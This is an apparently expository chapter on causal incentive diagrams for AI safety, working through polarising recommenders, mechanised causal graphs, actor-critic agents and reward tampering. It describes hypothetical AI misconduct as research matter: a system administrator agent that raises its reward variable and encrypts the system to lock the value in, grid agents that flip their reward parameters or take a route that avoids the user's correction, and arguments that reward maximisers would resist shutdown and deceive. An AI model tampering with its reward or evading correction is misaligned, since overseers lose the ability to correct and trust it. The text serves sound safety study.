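Now suppose that readers become harder to sway, and the polarising post makes only one in five of them extreme. Once engineers have refitted the model to new records, it predicts

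$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

clicks for the polarising post. This is less than 0.5, so the recommender switches to the neutral post. In general, the recommender polarises if the probability of a shift is above one third and not if it is below. Its policy depends on how easily readers change their minds, although the diagram contains no path along which a change of mind could matter.

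| Source of reward | Polarising post, shift probability 0.5 | Polarising post, shift probability 0.2 | Neutral post | Post shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.5 | Polarising, then neutral |
| Clicks predicted for the original reader | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Neutral in both cases |
| Clicks predicted from records of influenced readers | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.5 | Polarising, then neutral |

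None of this contradicts the theorem. If the polarising post stays up and the reader remains moderate, the fitted model still predicts 0.6, because it has no access to the reader's new opinion. By the definition, there is no control incentive, and the shift in opinion is a side effect. It is an unusual one, because the recommender would have made a different decision if posts had moved opinions less, whereas the lecturer who emptied the café would have decided the same way even if the café had drawn its customers from elsewhere.

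The theorem takes each variable's function as given and concerns only the influence that travels along the arrows. Here the influence is inside a function, because the rule that predicts clicks from a post was fitted to the behaviour of people whose minds earlier posts had changed. Everitt and colleagues had concluded that an agent with their proposed reward would treat any change to the user's opinions as irrelevant to its performance. With the fitted model, whether this particular reader changes their mind is irrelevant, but the polarising post scores well only because readers in general change theirs.

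Kenton and colleagues think the 2021 paper was probably referring to a different kind of click model. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* supports that reading, since it describes the proposal as learning a model of a person's preferences and then freezing it. But the objection is that both kinds of click model have the same diagram. If two systems share a diagram and only one of them is safe, the diagram cannot establish safety. Kenton and colleagues say the example casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis and its applications, including Ashurst and colleagues' study of unfair predictions, Kasirzadeh and Evans's work on recommenders, and a paper on reward tampering.

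### A mouse on the ice

A graph can show the dependence that the diagram misses only if it has nodes for the functions themselves. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops such graphs to show how players' strategies depend on one another and on the rules of a game. Kenton and colleagues use a variant, which they explain with an example about a mouse.

The mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. There is ice on the ground, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese on the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left-hand square otherwise. The ordinary diagram has three nodes in a row:

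$$D \text{ (choice)} \to X \text{ (position)} \to U \text{ (cheese)}.$$

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

A mechanised causal graph gives each of these variables a second node, its mechanism, which Kenton and colleagues mark with a tilde. Here $\widetilde{X}$ is how position depends on choice, given by the number $p$, $\widetilde{U}$ is how the cheese depends on position, given by the number $q$, and $\widetilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable and can also have arrows to other mechanisms. If the cheese moves and $q$ falls to 0.1, a mouse that knows about the change goes left, so there is an arrow from $\widetilde{U}$ to $\widetilde{D}$. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, it should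 again go left, so there is an arrow from $\widetilde{X}$ to $\widetilde{D}$. These arrows point the opposite way from those among the ordinary variables because the mouse's rule for choosing depends on what determines its position, even though the choice itself comes before the position.

The mouse "knows about the change" if it has had a chance to learn from it. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse back on the middle square many times, so that it learns from earlier attempts. They intervene on a mechanism by changing the ice or the cheese on every attempt and waiting until the mouse has finished learning. They intervene on an ordinary variable by moving the mouse by hand on one later attempt, when it has no chance to adapt. Ward and colleagues give a practical version of the test for machine learning systems. An arrow runs from one mechanism to another if changing the first and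 retraining the system would change the second, with all the other mechanisms held fixed.

This test is about what training would produce. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. A thermostat on the wall does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. Similarly, for most reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, they count the training process as an agent but usually not the finished policy. So when they say that a recommender adapts to how opinions move, they mean the recommender together with its training. A finished recommender with fixed weights would keep showing polarising posts even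 long after readers had stopped responding to them.

### Finding the decisions by experiment

The mouse cares about the ice only because the ice affects whether it gets the cheese. Mechanised graphs record this distinction with *terminal* edges, which mark what an agent values for its own sake. An edge from $\widetilde{W}$ to $\widetilde{V}$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- $\widetilde{V}$ still responds to $\widetilde{W}$ when the variables directly downstream of $W$ no longer depend on $W$.
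- $\widetilde{V}$ stops responding to $\widetilde{W}$ when the variables directly downstream of $V$ no longer depend on $V$.

The edge from $\widetilde{U}$ to $\widetilde{D}$ is terminal. The first condition holds trivially because nothing is downstream of the cheese. The second holds because a mouse whose choice has no effect on its position has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves. The edge from $\widetilde{X}$ to $\widetilde{D}$ fails the first condition because the mouse would stop caring about the ice if finding the cheese no longer depended on position.

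Kenton and colleagues turn these definitions into a procedure for discovering agents. For every ordered pair of nodes, including mechanisms, an experimenter fixes all the other nodes, varies the first node, and draws an arrow from it to the second if the second's distribution changes. Further experiments, which cut variables off from their effects, identify the terminal edges. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the procedure recovers the original diagram.

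A theorem guarantees a correct diagram under five assumptions. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form a connected group separate from every other agent's. Otherwise, the diagram would show a person and a robot with a shared goal as one agent. Agents must respond optimally to any combination of changes in the mechanisms. If several decision rules are equally good, an agent must choose among them in a fixed order of preference. Only decisions may have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. Finally, the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

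Some of these assumptions are hard to accept for trained systems. The fixed order of preference rules out unmotivated switches between equally good rules, but the example of the two equally accurate grade predictors showed that training can settle on either of two rules for no reason. If training switched between them during an experiment, the procedure would draw an arrow that should not be there. The procedure can also miss an arrow if the system is not optimal, because a poorly trained system may fail to respond to a change that a better one would exploit. Missing an arrow is the more dangerous mistake, because every safety claim in this field depends on an arrow being absent.

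The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy outside a simulator. An experimenter can change the ice under a simulated mouse, but nobody can set the probability that a post changes a real person's mind. Kenton and colleagues suggest using the procedure for thought experiments too, and one is enough for the recommender. Engineers who know that their click model came from records of influenced readers can work out that if those readers had reacted differently, the records would have been different, and so would the model.

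The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a graph containing a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. In this graph, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the analyst leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the analyst leaves out correctness instead.

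### The arrow into the reward

For the recommender with the fitted click model, the mechanised graph contains the path

$$\widetilde{\text{influenced opinions}} \to \widetilde{\text{predicted clicks}} \to \widetilde{\text{posts}}.$$

If readers reacted differently to posts, engineers would fit a different click model, and the recommender would learn a different policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence, because the system adapts its behaviour to how its recommendations affect people. If the click model instead describes the original reader, the first arrow is missing, so the path does not exist.

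Running the full discovery procedure would not, by itself, have exposed the problem, because the arrow into the mechanism for predicted clicks is not terminal. Predicted clicks have no downstream effects to cut off, so their mechanism keeps responding and the second condition fails. When the procedure converts the mechanised graph back into an ordinary diagram, it labels the nodes using only the terminal edges, and it returns the 2021 diagram. That diagram is correct by the theorem's standard, but it cannot show the arrow that reveals the problem, so an analyst has to keep the mechanised graph as well.

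To fix this problem, Kenton and colleagues propose trusting graphical incentive analysis only if no mechanisms except those of decisions have incoming arrows. The fitted click model does not meet this condition, but a reward that programmers write by hand, such as the score in a video game, does, because nobody rewrites the scoring rule when players find a new way to score.

Kenton and colleagues consider the condition reasonable in many cases, because researchers in causality often assume that mechanisms are independent. The standard example is the effect of altitude on temperature, which follows the same physical law in every country. But they say the assumption breaks down when agents help generate the data. They name sociological data and reinforcement learning data as likely cases, and click records are a mixture of the two.

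Hammond and colleagues build the condition into their graphs, where an arrow between mechanisms can only end at a decision rule. A click model that engineers fit to data therefore cannot be an ordinary node in such a graph if the analyst wants to show what it depends on. The analyst could add the actual clicks and the model's prediction error, and treat the fitting of the click model as a decision whose utility is accuracy. But there would then be two agents in the diagram, and the single-decision criterion would no longer apply. (Systems that train an actor alongside a critic raise the same difficulty.)

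### How often does a learned reward pass?

Taken literally, the repair excludes almost every reward that comes from data about people. Even a good model of the original readers has to learn what moderate readers like, and if their tastes changed, retraining would change its predictions. A diagram that includes those tastes therefore has an arrow from their mechanism to the mechanism of the reward. Designers want this arrow, because they use a learned reward so that it will follow people's preferences. The repair excludes this arrow along with the one that causes the trouble.

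A narrower condition looks more useful for a claim about opinions. Suppose posts began to move opinions more or less than they do now, and everything else stayed the same. If retraining would change neither the reward nor the policy, the recommender is not exploiting the effect. The model of the original reader passes this test because it predicts 0.3 for the polarising post whatever the probability of a shift, but the fitted model fails it.

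That narrower condition is a plausible reading of the example rather than a theorem. Kenton and colleagues left a general analysis of dependent mechanisms to future work. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) still described combining mechanised graphs with incentive analysis as something that should be possible. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) supplies one part of this work by identifying which interventions preserve the dependencies between mechanisms. Its example is a firm whose hiring policy depends on how workers decide whether to go to university, a dependence that a regulator might want to break.

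Researchers still use the original criterion. *MONA* (2025) applies it to a training method that rewards an agent for the immediate result of each action and for an overseer's approval of that action. It proves that the agent has no control incentive on any later state of the world. But an overseer with any foresight would approve of different actions if actions had different long-term consequences. The mechanism behind the approval therefore depends on how later states come about, and the agent's policy depends on this too, through the overseer. The method intends this dependence, since it relies on the overseer to think ahead so that the agent does not have to. An arrow into the reward's mechanism shows that the result from the original criterion is incomplete, but someone still has to judge whether the dependence is harmful.

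Common practice in recommender systems gives little reason for optimism. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that engineers fit click models by regressing recorded clicks on the recommendation and the features used to personalise it. The paper verifies that this is sound causal inference and that it estimates the effect of a recommendation on clicks. It describes a problem that arises when a new model ignores a feature that the old system used.

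But a sound estimate of this effect is exactly what makes the recommender polarise. If an engineer asks how many clicks the polarising post will get, the right answer is 0.6, and half the readers who see it will have changed their minds first. Better statistics will only bring the model closer to 0.6. The safe reward needs the answer to another question, which is how many clicks the post would get from a reader whose opinion it had not changed. That answer is 0.3, and the engineer cannot find it in a table of posts and clicks. To estimate it, the platform would have to know what readers thought at the moment they clicked. (Path-specific training, a later proposal, aims at quantities of this second kind.)

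The safety of the 2021 design thus depends on how the click model is trained, and the usual training method produces the wrong kind of model. An auditor checking the safety claim would learn more from the training data than from the diagram.

### Which nodes are mechanisms?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that smells whether the cheese is on the left or the right and walks towards it. One can draw the location of the cheese as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as a mechanism to which its decision rule adapts. The two drawings represent essentially the same causal model, but the discovery procedure finds an agent only in the second. They also call the procedure theoretical rather than practical.

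Their alternative needs no mechanism nodes. It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. With two possible actions, the highest score is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese gets this score for the goal of obtaining cheese, and a mouse that does so 80% of the time gets 0.19.

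This measure avoids the arbitrary labels, but it does not show whether a recommender is trying to influence its readers' opinions. A recommender that always shows the polarising post gets 0.69 for the goal of making readers extreme. One that always shows the neutral post, because a model of the original reader predicts more clicks for it, also gets 0.69 for the goal of keeping readers moderate. But the second recommender would show the same post whatever effect it had on opinions. The score reflects what a system does under current conditions, and those conditions have to change before we can tell a goal from a side effect. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might separate true goals from spurious ones.

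So the distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables is useful, even if it involves some judgement. For a recommender, the judgement is fairly easy. One reader's opinion on one day is an ordinary variable, and how readers in general react to posts is a mechanism. Engineers retrain the system on thousands of readers' changes of mind, but they cannot retrain it on just one reader's.

### Two diagrams that fit the same data

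Even when the diagram includes the mechanisms, the conclusion depends on the arrows between the ordinary variables, which a platform's data may not determine. The lecture example, based on a pair of diagrams in the appendix to *Agent Incentives*, showed this for attendance and test scores, and the same can happen with opinions and clicks.

Suppose the polarising post now makes every moderate reader extreme, and 60% of them click on it. One analyst believes the new opinion is responsible, and that only 30% would have clicked if they had stayed moderate. Another believes the post's catchy headline would have drawn clicks from 60% of them whatever their opinion. Only the first analyst draws an arrow from opinion to clicks. If the recommender's reward is actual clicks, only that analyst's diagram has a control incentive on opinion.

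No policy, including choosing posts at random, produces data that would distinguish the two, because everyone who sees the polarising post also becomes extreme. Platforms routinely run randomised experiments on what they show people. These experiments provide good evidence about how posts affect clicks, but no evidence about whether the effect runs through opinions.

The original numbers look more informative. Half the readers stay moderate after the polarising post and click on it 30% of the time, while those who become extreme click on it 90% of the time. In a structural causal influence model, whose background variables are independent, this difference requires an arrow from opinion to clicks. But suppose a third analyst adds a node for mood, and half of all readers are angry when they open the site. The polarising post makes the angry readers extreme, and their anger also makes them click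 on it 90% of the time. Calm readers stay moderate and click on it 30% of the time. Mood doesn't affect clicks on the neutral post.

If nobody records mood, this diagram produces the same data on posts, opinions and clicks as the original one under every policy, but it has no arrow from opinion to clicks. An angry reader who stayed moderate would click just as often, so the polarising post would still earn 0.6, and there is no control incentive on opinion.

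The recommender shows the polarising post whether opinions or mood drive clicks. The two cases would differ only if readers became harder to persuade but no less angry. If opinions drive clicks, clicks on the post would then fall, and a retrained recommender would stop showing it. If mood drives them, neither the clicks nor the recommender's policy would change. A platform cannot test this by changing which posts it shows.

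## Actor and critic: which part of the system is the agent

The decision node in the recommender's diagram was clear. Many reinforcement learning systems, however, contain two learned parts, and an analyst has to choose which to draw as an agent before applying any criterion. The wrong choice can leave an incentive out of the diagram.

*Actor-critic* methods are a well-known family of such systems. The critic learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and the actor learns to take the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues analyse a single-step version. The actor's action $A$ affects a state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The critic outputs a list $Q$ with one estimate for each action, and $Y = Q(A)$ is the estimate for the actor's action. The actor's utility is $Y$, and the critic's is $W = -(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when the estimate matches the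 reward.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a crowd, arriving on time with probability 0.3, or a long route around it, arriving on time with probability 0.8. An on-time delivery earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and a late one with probability 0.1. Otherwise the reward is 0. The expected reward is then 0.34 for the short route and 0.74 for the long one. An accurate critic outputs these two values, and the actor takes the long route.

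### Christiano's objection

The actor only does what the critic recommends, so an analyst might draw its action as an ordinary variable, as one would draw a motor. That leaves the critic as the only agent:

$$Q \to Y \to W, \qquad A \to Y, \qquad A \to S \to R \to W.$$

The only directed path from the decision $Q$ to the utility $W$ runs through $Y$. Neither the state nor the reward lies on it, so the graphical criterion rules out a control incentive on either. Yet the system clearly steers both. If the designers rewarded late deliveries instead of on-time ones, training would produce a robot that took the short route and was usually late.

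Kenton and colleagues credit this objection to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who raised it privately in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis based on diagrams. Drawing the actor as the only agent does not help, because its utility is $Y$ and no arrow leads from the state or the reward to $Y$. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) that neither part has an incentive to influence the state under the criterion. An analyst could check the two parts separately and wrongly conclude that the whole robot has no incentive to affect when parcels arrive.

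### Two agents in the mechanised graph

Kenton and colleagues reply that the critic-only diagram is a modelling mistake that their discovery procedure would have caught. For example, if roadworks cut the robot's chance of arriving on time by the long route from 0.8 to 0.1, the expected reward of that route falls to 0.18.

First hold the actor's rule fixed and retrain the critic. Its estimate for the long route drops from 0.74 to 0.18, so the mechanised graph needs an arrow from $\widetilde{S}$ to $\widetilde{Q}$. Now hold the critic at its old estimates and retrain the actor. It still takes the long route, because 0.74 is still the larger number, so there is no arrow from $\widetilde{S}$ to $\widetilde{A}$. But the actor's rule does change if the critic's estimates change. News of the roadworks therefore reaches the actor only through the critic:

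$$\widetilde{S} \to \widetilde{Q} \to \widetilde{A}.$$

The experiments that cut variables off from their effects show a terminal edge from $\widetilde{Y}$ to $\widetilde{A}$ and another from $\widetilde{W}$ to $\widetilde{Q}$. The edge from $\widetilde{S}$ to $\widetilde{Q}$ is not terminal, because the critic stops responding to the state once the state no longer affects the reward. The action and the critic's output are therefore both decisions, with separate utilities. Since no terminal edge joins the two decision-utility pairs, the correct diagram has two agents.

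After the recommender example, Kenton and colleagues proposed that only the mechanisms of decisions may have incoming arrows. Checking this condition would also have revealed the problem here. The actor's mechanism has an incoming arrow in the critic-only diagram, and the critic's mechanism has one in the actor-only diagram. The critic's mechanism has one for the same reason the fitted click model's does, which is that the critic is a learned reward from the actor's side.

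Even a correct diagram is not enough to determine what the robot has an incentive to influence, because the control incentive criterion applies only to one agent with one decision.

### The same robot with one agent

Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser diagram, which leaves out the critic and makes the reward the utility:

$$A \to S \to R.$$

The incentive reappears here. If the robot takes the long route but arrives as punctually as it would have by the short one, its expected reward is 0.34 instead of 0.74.

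They call this an accurate but less detailed description of the same system, but they don't argue for it. Jørgensen and colleagues do, using *causal abstraction*, a test of whether a simple model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The test compares two procedures: intervening in the detailed model and translating the result, or translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model. The simple model passes if both give the same answer. For any probabilities of punctuality and reward, an actor that follows an accurate critic takes the same route as a single agent that maximises expected reward. Before the roadworks both take the long route, and afterwards both take the short one. The single-agent model therefore passes, and its agent has a utility that neither the actor nor the critic has.

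This proof gives the critic correct estimates for both actions, whatever the actor does. But the critic's utility depends only on its estimate for the action taken, so it doesn't guarantee that both are correct. Suppose that after the roadworks the critic estimates 0.18 for the long route and 0.1 for the short one. The actor then takes the long route, where the critic's estimate is correct, and the critic's mistake about the short route doesn't lower its utility. Neither part can do better by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but the robot earns 0.18 when it could earn 0.34. The one-agent diagram fits only if the actor tries both routes often enough in training for the critic to learn about each.

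The critic even scores better in this bad equilibrium. Its expected squared error is about 0.15 on the long route, against 0.22 on the short one, because a route that usually fails is easier to predict. A critic that anticipated the actor's response would gain by understating the short route:

$$\widetilde{Q} \to \widetilde{A} \to A \to S \to R \to W.$$

The usual way of training a critic treats the actor's choices as given, so it does not encourage the critic to use this trick. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar path in another example, but leave open which agents would learn to use one.

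The coarse diagram also cannot represent a change to the critic. If a bug raised the critic's estimate for the short route to 0.9, the actor would take that route whatever the true reward. Anyone worried about errors or sabotage in the critic needs the detailed diagram.

### Influence that two agents exert together

Some groups of agents have no faithful one-agent description. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and share a utility, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if they differ. A single agent making both choices would choose 1 for each. Two agents that each respond optimally to the other can also both settle on 0, since neither gains by switching alone. The one-agent model predicts only one of these two outcomes, so it fails the test. If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt, both choose 1 and the one-agent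 model is valid.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure would label these two as one agent, because terminal edges link both decisions to the same utility. It labels the actor and the critic as two agents, although together they can act as one. A shared utility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to act like a single agent, and the procedure's groupings are a poor guide to which joint incentives need checking.

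Researchers still lack a concept of incentive for several agents. Kenton and colleagues say it should capture how the actor and critic jointly influence the state and the reward. Later work has produced useful parts of such a concept. Hammond and colleagues provide a way to ask whether setting a variable would raise an agent's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium of a game. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* drops the assumption that either all agents or none know of an intervention before they choose their policies. The revised version of *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) discusses several ways to extend incentive concepts to more than one decision.

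Causal abstraction comes closest to an answer because it lets an analyst justify a one-agent diagram and then apply the old criterion to it. But the analyst has to propose the coarse model and check it against the functions in the detailed one, whereas the old criterion was attractive because it could be applied using only the arrows.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result that rules agents out. Under certain conditions on the abstraction, a node in the coarse model is not an agent if the parts behind it never adapt to changes elsewhere, except in the trivial sense in which anything maximises a constant. They suggest that such results could help show that AI systems set to debate each other, as a check on their honesty, are not colluding. This result would not help much, because debaters that learn from their debates adapt.

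To measure how closely a group resembles an agent, they also simulated five countries and 1,000 citizens who vote on pollution. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They ran two simulations that differed only in the voting rule. When the median vote decided, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 89% compared with assuming no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it increased the error by 9%, though pollution is hard to predict under that rule in any case.

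### Agents and the processes that make them

All these experiments use Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They contrast a firm with a rock. The firm sets a price to maximise profit, and would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. A definition based only on what a system actually does could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

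As the recommender section explained, a thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. In the discussion below Kenton and colleagues' online summary, one of the paper's authors extends this to the spinal reflex. A reflex does not adapt, but it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so its agency comes from evolution. The same author wanted to develop a notion of "proper agents", which adapt without being redesigned, retrained or evolved again.

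The robot's actor is like the thermostat. Once training ends, engineers can deploy the actor alone, with its weights frozen. If the roadworks begin the next day, the robot keeps taking the long route and arrives late nine times out of ten. The training process was an agent under the definition, but the frozen actor generally is not.

For a system like this, a claim about "the agent's incentives" is a claim about training. A control incentive on punctuality means that every policy that is optimal for the reward relies on its effect on punctuality, so successful training should produce a policy that does. It does not mean that the deployed robot will find another way to be punctual when conditions change. (Which goal a trained system pursues in new conditions is a further question.)

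The same distinction applies to audits. The Causal Incentives Working Group's *UAI 2023 tutorial* (2023) contrasts checking the fairness of a fixed model with checking that of a training procedure. For a fixed model, the auditor chooses a fairness metric and computes it. For a training procedure, the auditor checks whether every optimal predictor would be unfair. In the example of the university's grade predictor, training created no incentive to respond to gender, yet one of the equally accurate predictors gave women lower grades. A developer who has proved that training creates no bad incentive therefore still has to test the trained model.

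### Adapting without retraining

This division is less clear for a model that adapts to what it reads. If a language model controls the robot and someone tells it about the roadworks, it may switch to the short route even though its weights have not changed. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They place language models at the top, partly because these models can learn from a prompt. They also propose changing mechanisms over different timescales to measure how fast a system adapts.

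*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows how a fixed policy can adapt. It adds the change in the environment, $\sigma$, to the policy's inputs:

$$\pi(d \mid \mathbf{pa}_D, \sigma).$$

The function stays the same while the decision varies with $\sigma$. A deployed language model can therefore itself be an agent with respect to changes that are described in its input or that it infers, while still being a frozen policy with respect to all others.

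Such a model is hard to represent in a mechanised graph. Roman Leventov, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' summary, objects that people and other reflective agents can change their policy after a single event. Representing this requires an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism, which mechanised graphs do not allow, and the discovery procedure stops with an error if it finds one. The analyst can avoid the error by drawing the message about the roadworks as an observation. The robot's change of route is then another output of a fixed policy, and experimenting on that policy no longer reveals an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* raised the same problem with its example of a mouse that smells the cheese.

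The context can also supply a goal. Suppose engineers trained the model to get high ratings from users, and its instructions are now to deliver parcels on time. A diagram with ratings as the utility may correctly show no causal path through the crowd on the short route, but a model that follows its instructions may have a strong reason to push through that crowd. The analyst needs a second diagram with punctuality as the utility, and perhaps a new one for each set of instructions.

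Experiments confirm that context alone can change what a model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a test with 396 pairs of decisions, in which the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the model's reasoning from another. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning, depending on how much of it they used, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the prompt.

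This is weak evidence of agency in Kenton and colleagues' sense. The researchers changed the reasoning, not the effects of the actions, and a model that went along with any reasoning in its context would behave the same way. A better test would be to tell the model that its actions now have different effects and check whether its choice changes as its supposed goal requires. This takes a new prompt instead of a new training run, but the result holds only for the goal the model pursues in that context.

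## An agent that can change its own reward function

In the delivery robot's diagram, the robot could not change the rule that turned punctuality into reward. In practice, a reward function is usually a program on a computer in the agent's environment, and a capable agent may find a way to edit it. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used causal influence diagrams to work out which agents would gain by editing their reward functions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) revised the analysis for a journal article with the same title.

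Tampering differs from the more familiar problem of an agent that exploits a badly written reward function without changing it. In one hypothetical case from the 2019 paper, an automated system administrator earns reward for keeping a computer system fast and secure. It finds a variable in memory that tracks its reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then starts encrypting the system with its own key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

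### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \Theta_t^{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_t^{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The two parameters are each +1 or −1, and each has a tile on the grid that flips its sign when the agent stands there. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended reward function has +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. In the revised version, the implemented reward function starts with −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. Another tile represents the user, who can correct the implemented reward function. The grid has one diamond and two rocks.

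A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it will actually receive. It flips the diamond parameter, pushes everything into the goal area and collects 3 points per step. The same goal area is worth 1 − 2 = −1 under the intended reward function.

To draw the diagram, let $A_1$ be the agent's first action, $\Theta_2$ the parameters after it, and $S_2$ everything else about the grid. The action can raise the next reward in two ways:

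$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2, \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

The designers want the agent to earn its reward only through $S_2$, by moving things around. The path through $\Theta_2$ represents the incentive to tamper with its reward function.

The path shows only that the diagram admits the incentive. Everitt and Hutter therefore claim that standard agents *may* have one, and they note an exception for a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward. Proving that the incentive is present takes numbers, such as the grid's 3 points with tampering and 2 without. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general proof for a model with a "rewire" action that fixes every later reward at a set value. Under its assumptions, rewiring strictly beats every course of action without tampering.

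*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an agent that maximises its reward until the end of time must also stop people from switching it off or undoing the change, so the mere possibility of tampering gives it a reason to preserve itself and to deceive. This follows if the agent maximises the reward it receives, but whether training on a reward produces such an agent is a separate question.

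### Deciding what counts as the reward function

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning environment as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. In this description, the reward function's parameters are just part of the state, so nothing identifies flipping the diamond tile as tampering.

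A video game could use the same grid, with levers as the tiles, and the player could be meant to discover that one lever makes diamonds valuable. The game would have the same states, moves, rewards and best policy as the original. But a player who pulls the lever has solved the puzzle, while the agent that flips the parameter has tampered with its reward function.

For this reason, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues hold that nobody can tell from a standard Markov decision process whether an agent is tampering. Someone must first divide the state into two parts, call one the reward function, and say which reward function the designers intended. The separate node for $\Theta$ represents that decision but doesn't justify it. Two analysts who divide the state differently will disagree about tampering even if they agree about everything the agent does and why.

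It is easy on a grid to distinguish changes that improve an agent from changes that only make its results look better. This is much harder for self-improving agents, whose job includes rewriting their own harness, the code around a model that runs its tools and checks. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later iterations inherit the altered components, so integrity failures can accumulate instead of ending with a single task. Its audit examines the successive code changes and needs a taxonomy to sort them.

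### Judging the future by today's reward function

The remedy is older than the diagrams. Everitt and Hutter trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on *Gödel machines*, hypothetical agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. Such an agent should evaluate its possible futures with the reward function it has now. A standard agent at time $t$ maximises the first of the following sums, and an agent that uses *current-reward-function optimisation* maximises the second:

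$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} R(S_k; \Theta_k)\Big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} R(S_k; \Theta_t)\Big].$$

Changing only the subscript removes the gain from tampering. The initial parameters give a diamond in the goal area −1 point, and this calculation still uses those parameters after the agent has flipped the tile. The agent therefore does best by gathering the two rocks, for 2 points per step.

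To do this, the agent must be able to query the reward function for the value of a state it has only imagined. Everitt and Hutter call this *query access*, and think it is feasible in many applications because the reward function is usually a program. Planning ahead with a model of the environment is not enough, because many agents that do so also learn to predict their reward from the rewards they have received. If such an agent walks over the parameter tiles a few times by accident, a good model will learn that this can lead to high rewards, and the agent will start to prefer plans that include walking over them.

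An agent of this kind still has to predict its later actions, which will follow whatever reward function is in force at the time. Everitt and Hutter describe two ways to handle this. A *change-aware* agent (they call it "TI-aware", for time inconsistency) works backwards from the end of the episode and accounts for how altered parameters would change its behaviour. A *change-blind* agent ("TI-unaware") plans as if all its later actions would serve its current reward function.

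An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the agent's attitude to correction. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent can take two routes to the rocks. The short route leads past the user, who will correct the parameters, and the long route avoids the user. If the agent takes the short route, whatever it gathers is in the goal area for 15 steps, compared with 12 if it takes the long one.

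The change-aware agent predicts that after a correction it would gather the diamond instead of the rocks. Under its current reward function, the short route is therefore worth 15 × (−1) = −15 and the long route is worth 12 × 2 = 24, so the agent takes the long route and avoids the user.

The change-blind agent assumes it will gather rocks in either case, so it values the short route at 30 and the long one at 24. It takes the short route, meets the user, and from then on optimizes the corrected reward function. It gathers the diamond and receives 1 point per step.

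| Agent | What it gathers | Reward received per step | Value by the intended reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Change-aware | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Change-blind, once corrected | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that receives the least reward is the only one that does what the user wants. The change-aware agent does even worse for the user than the one that tampers, because it protects initial parameters that are wrong. If those parameters had been right, the user would have welcomed this protection, since it also guards the reward function against accidents and other people's interference.

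### What a change-blind agent leaves undone

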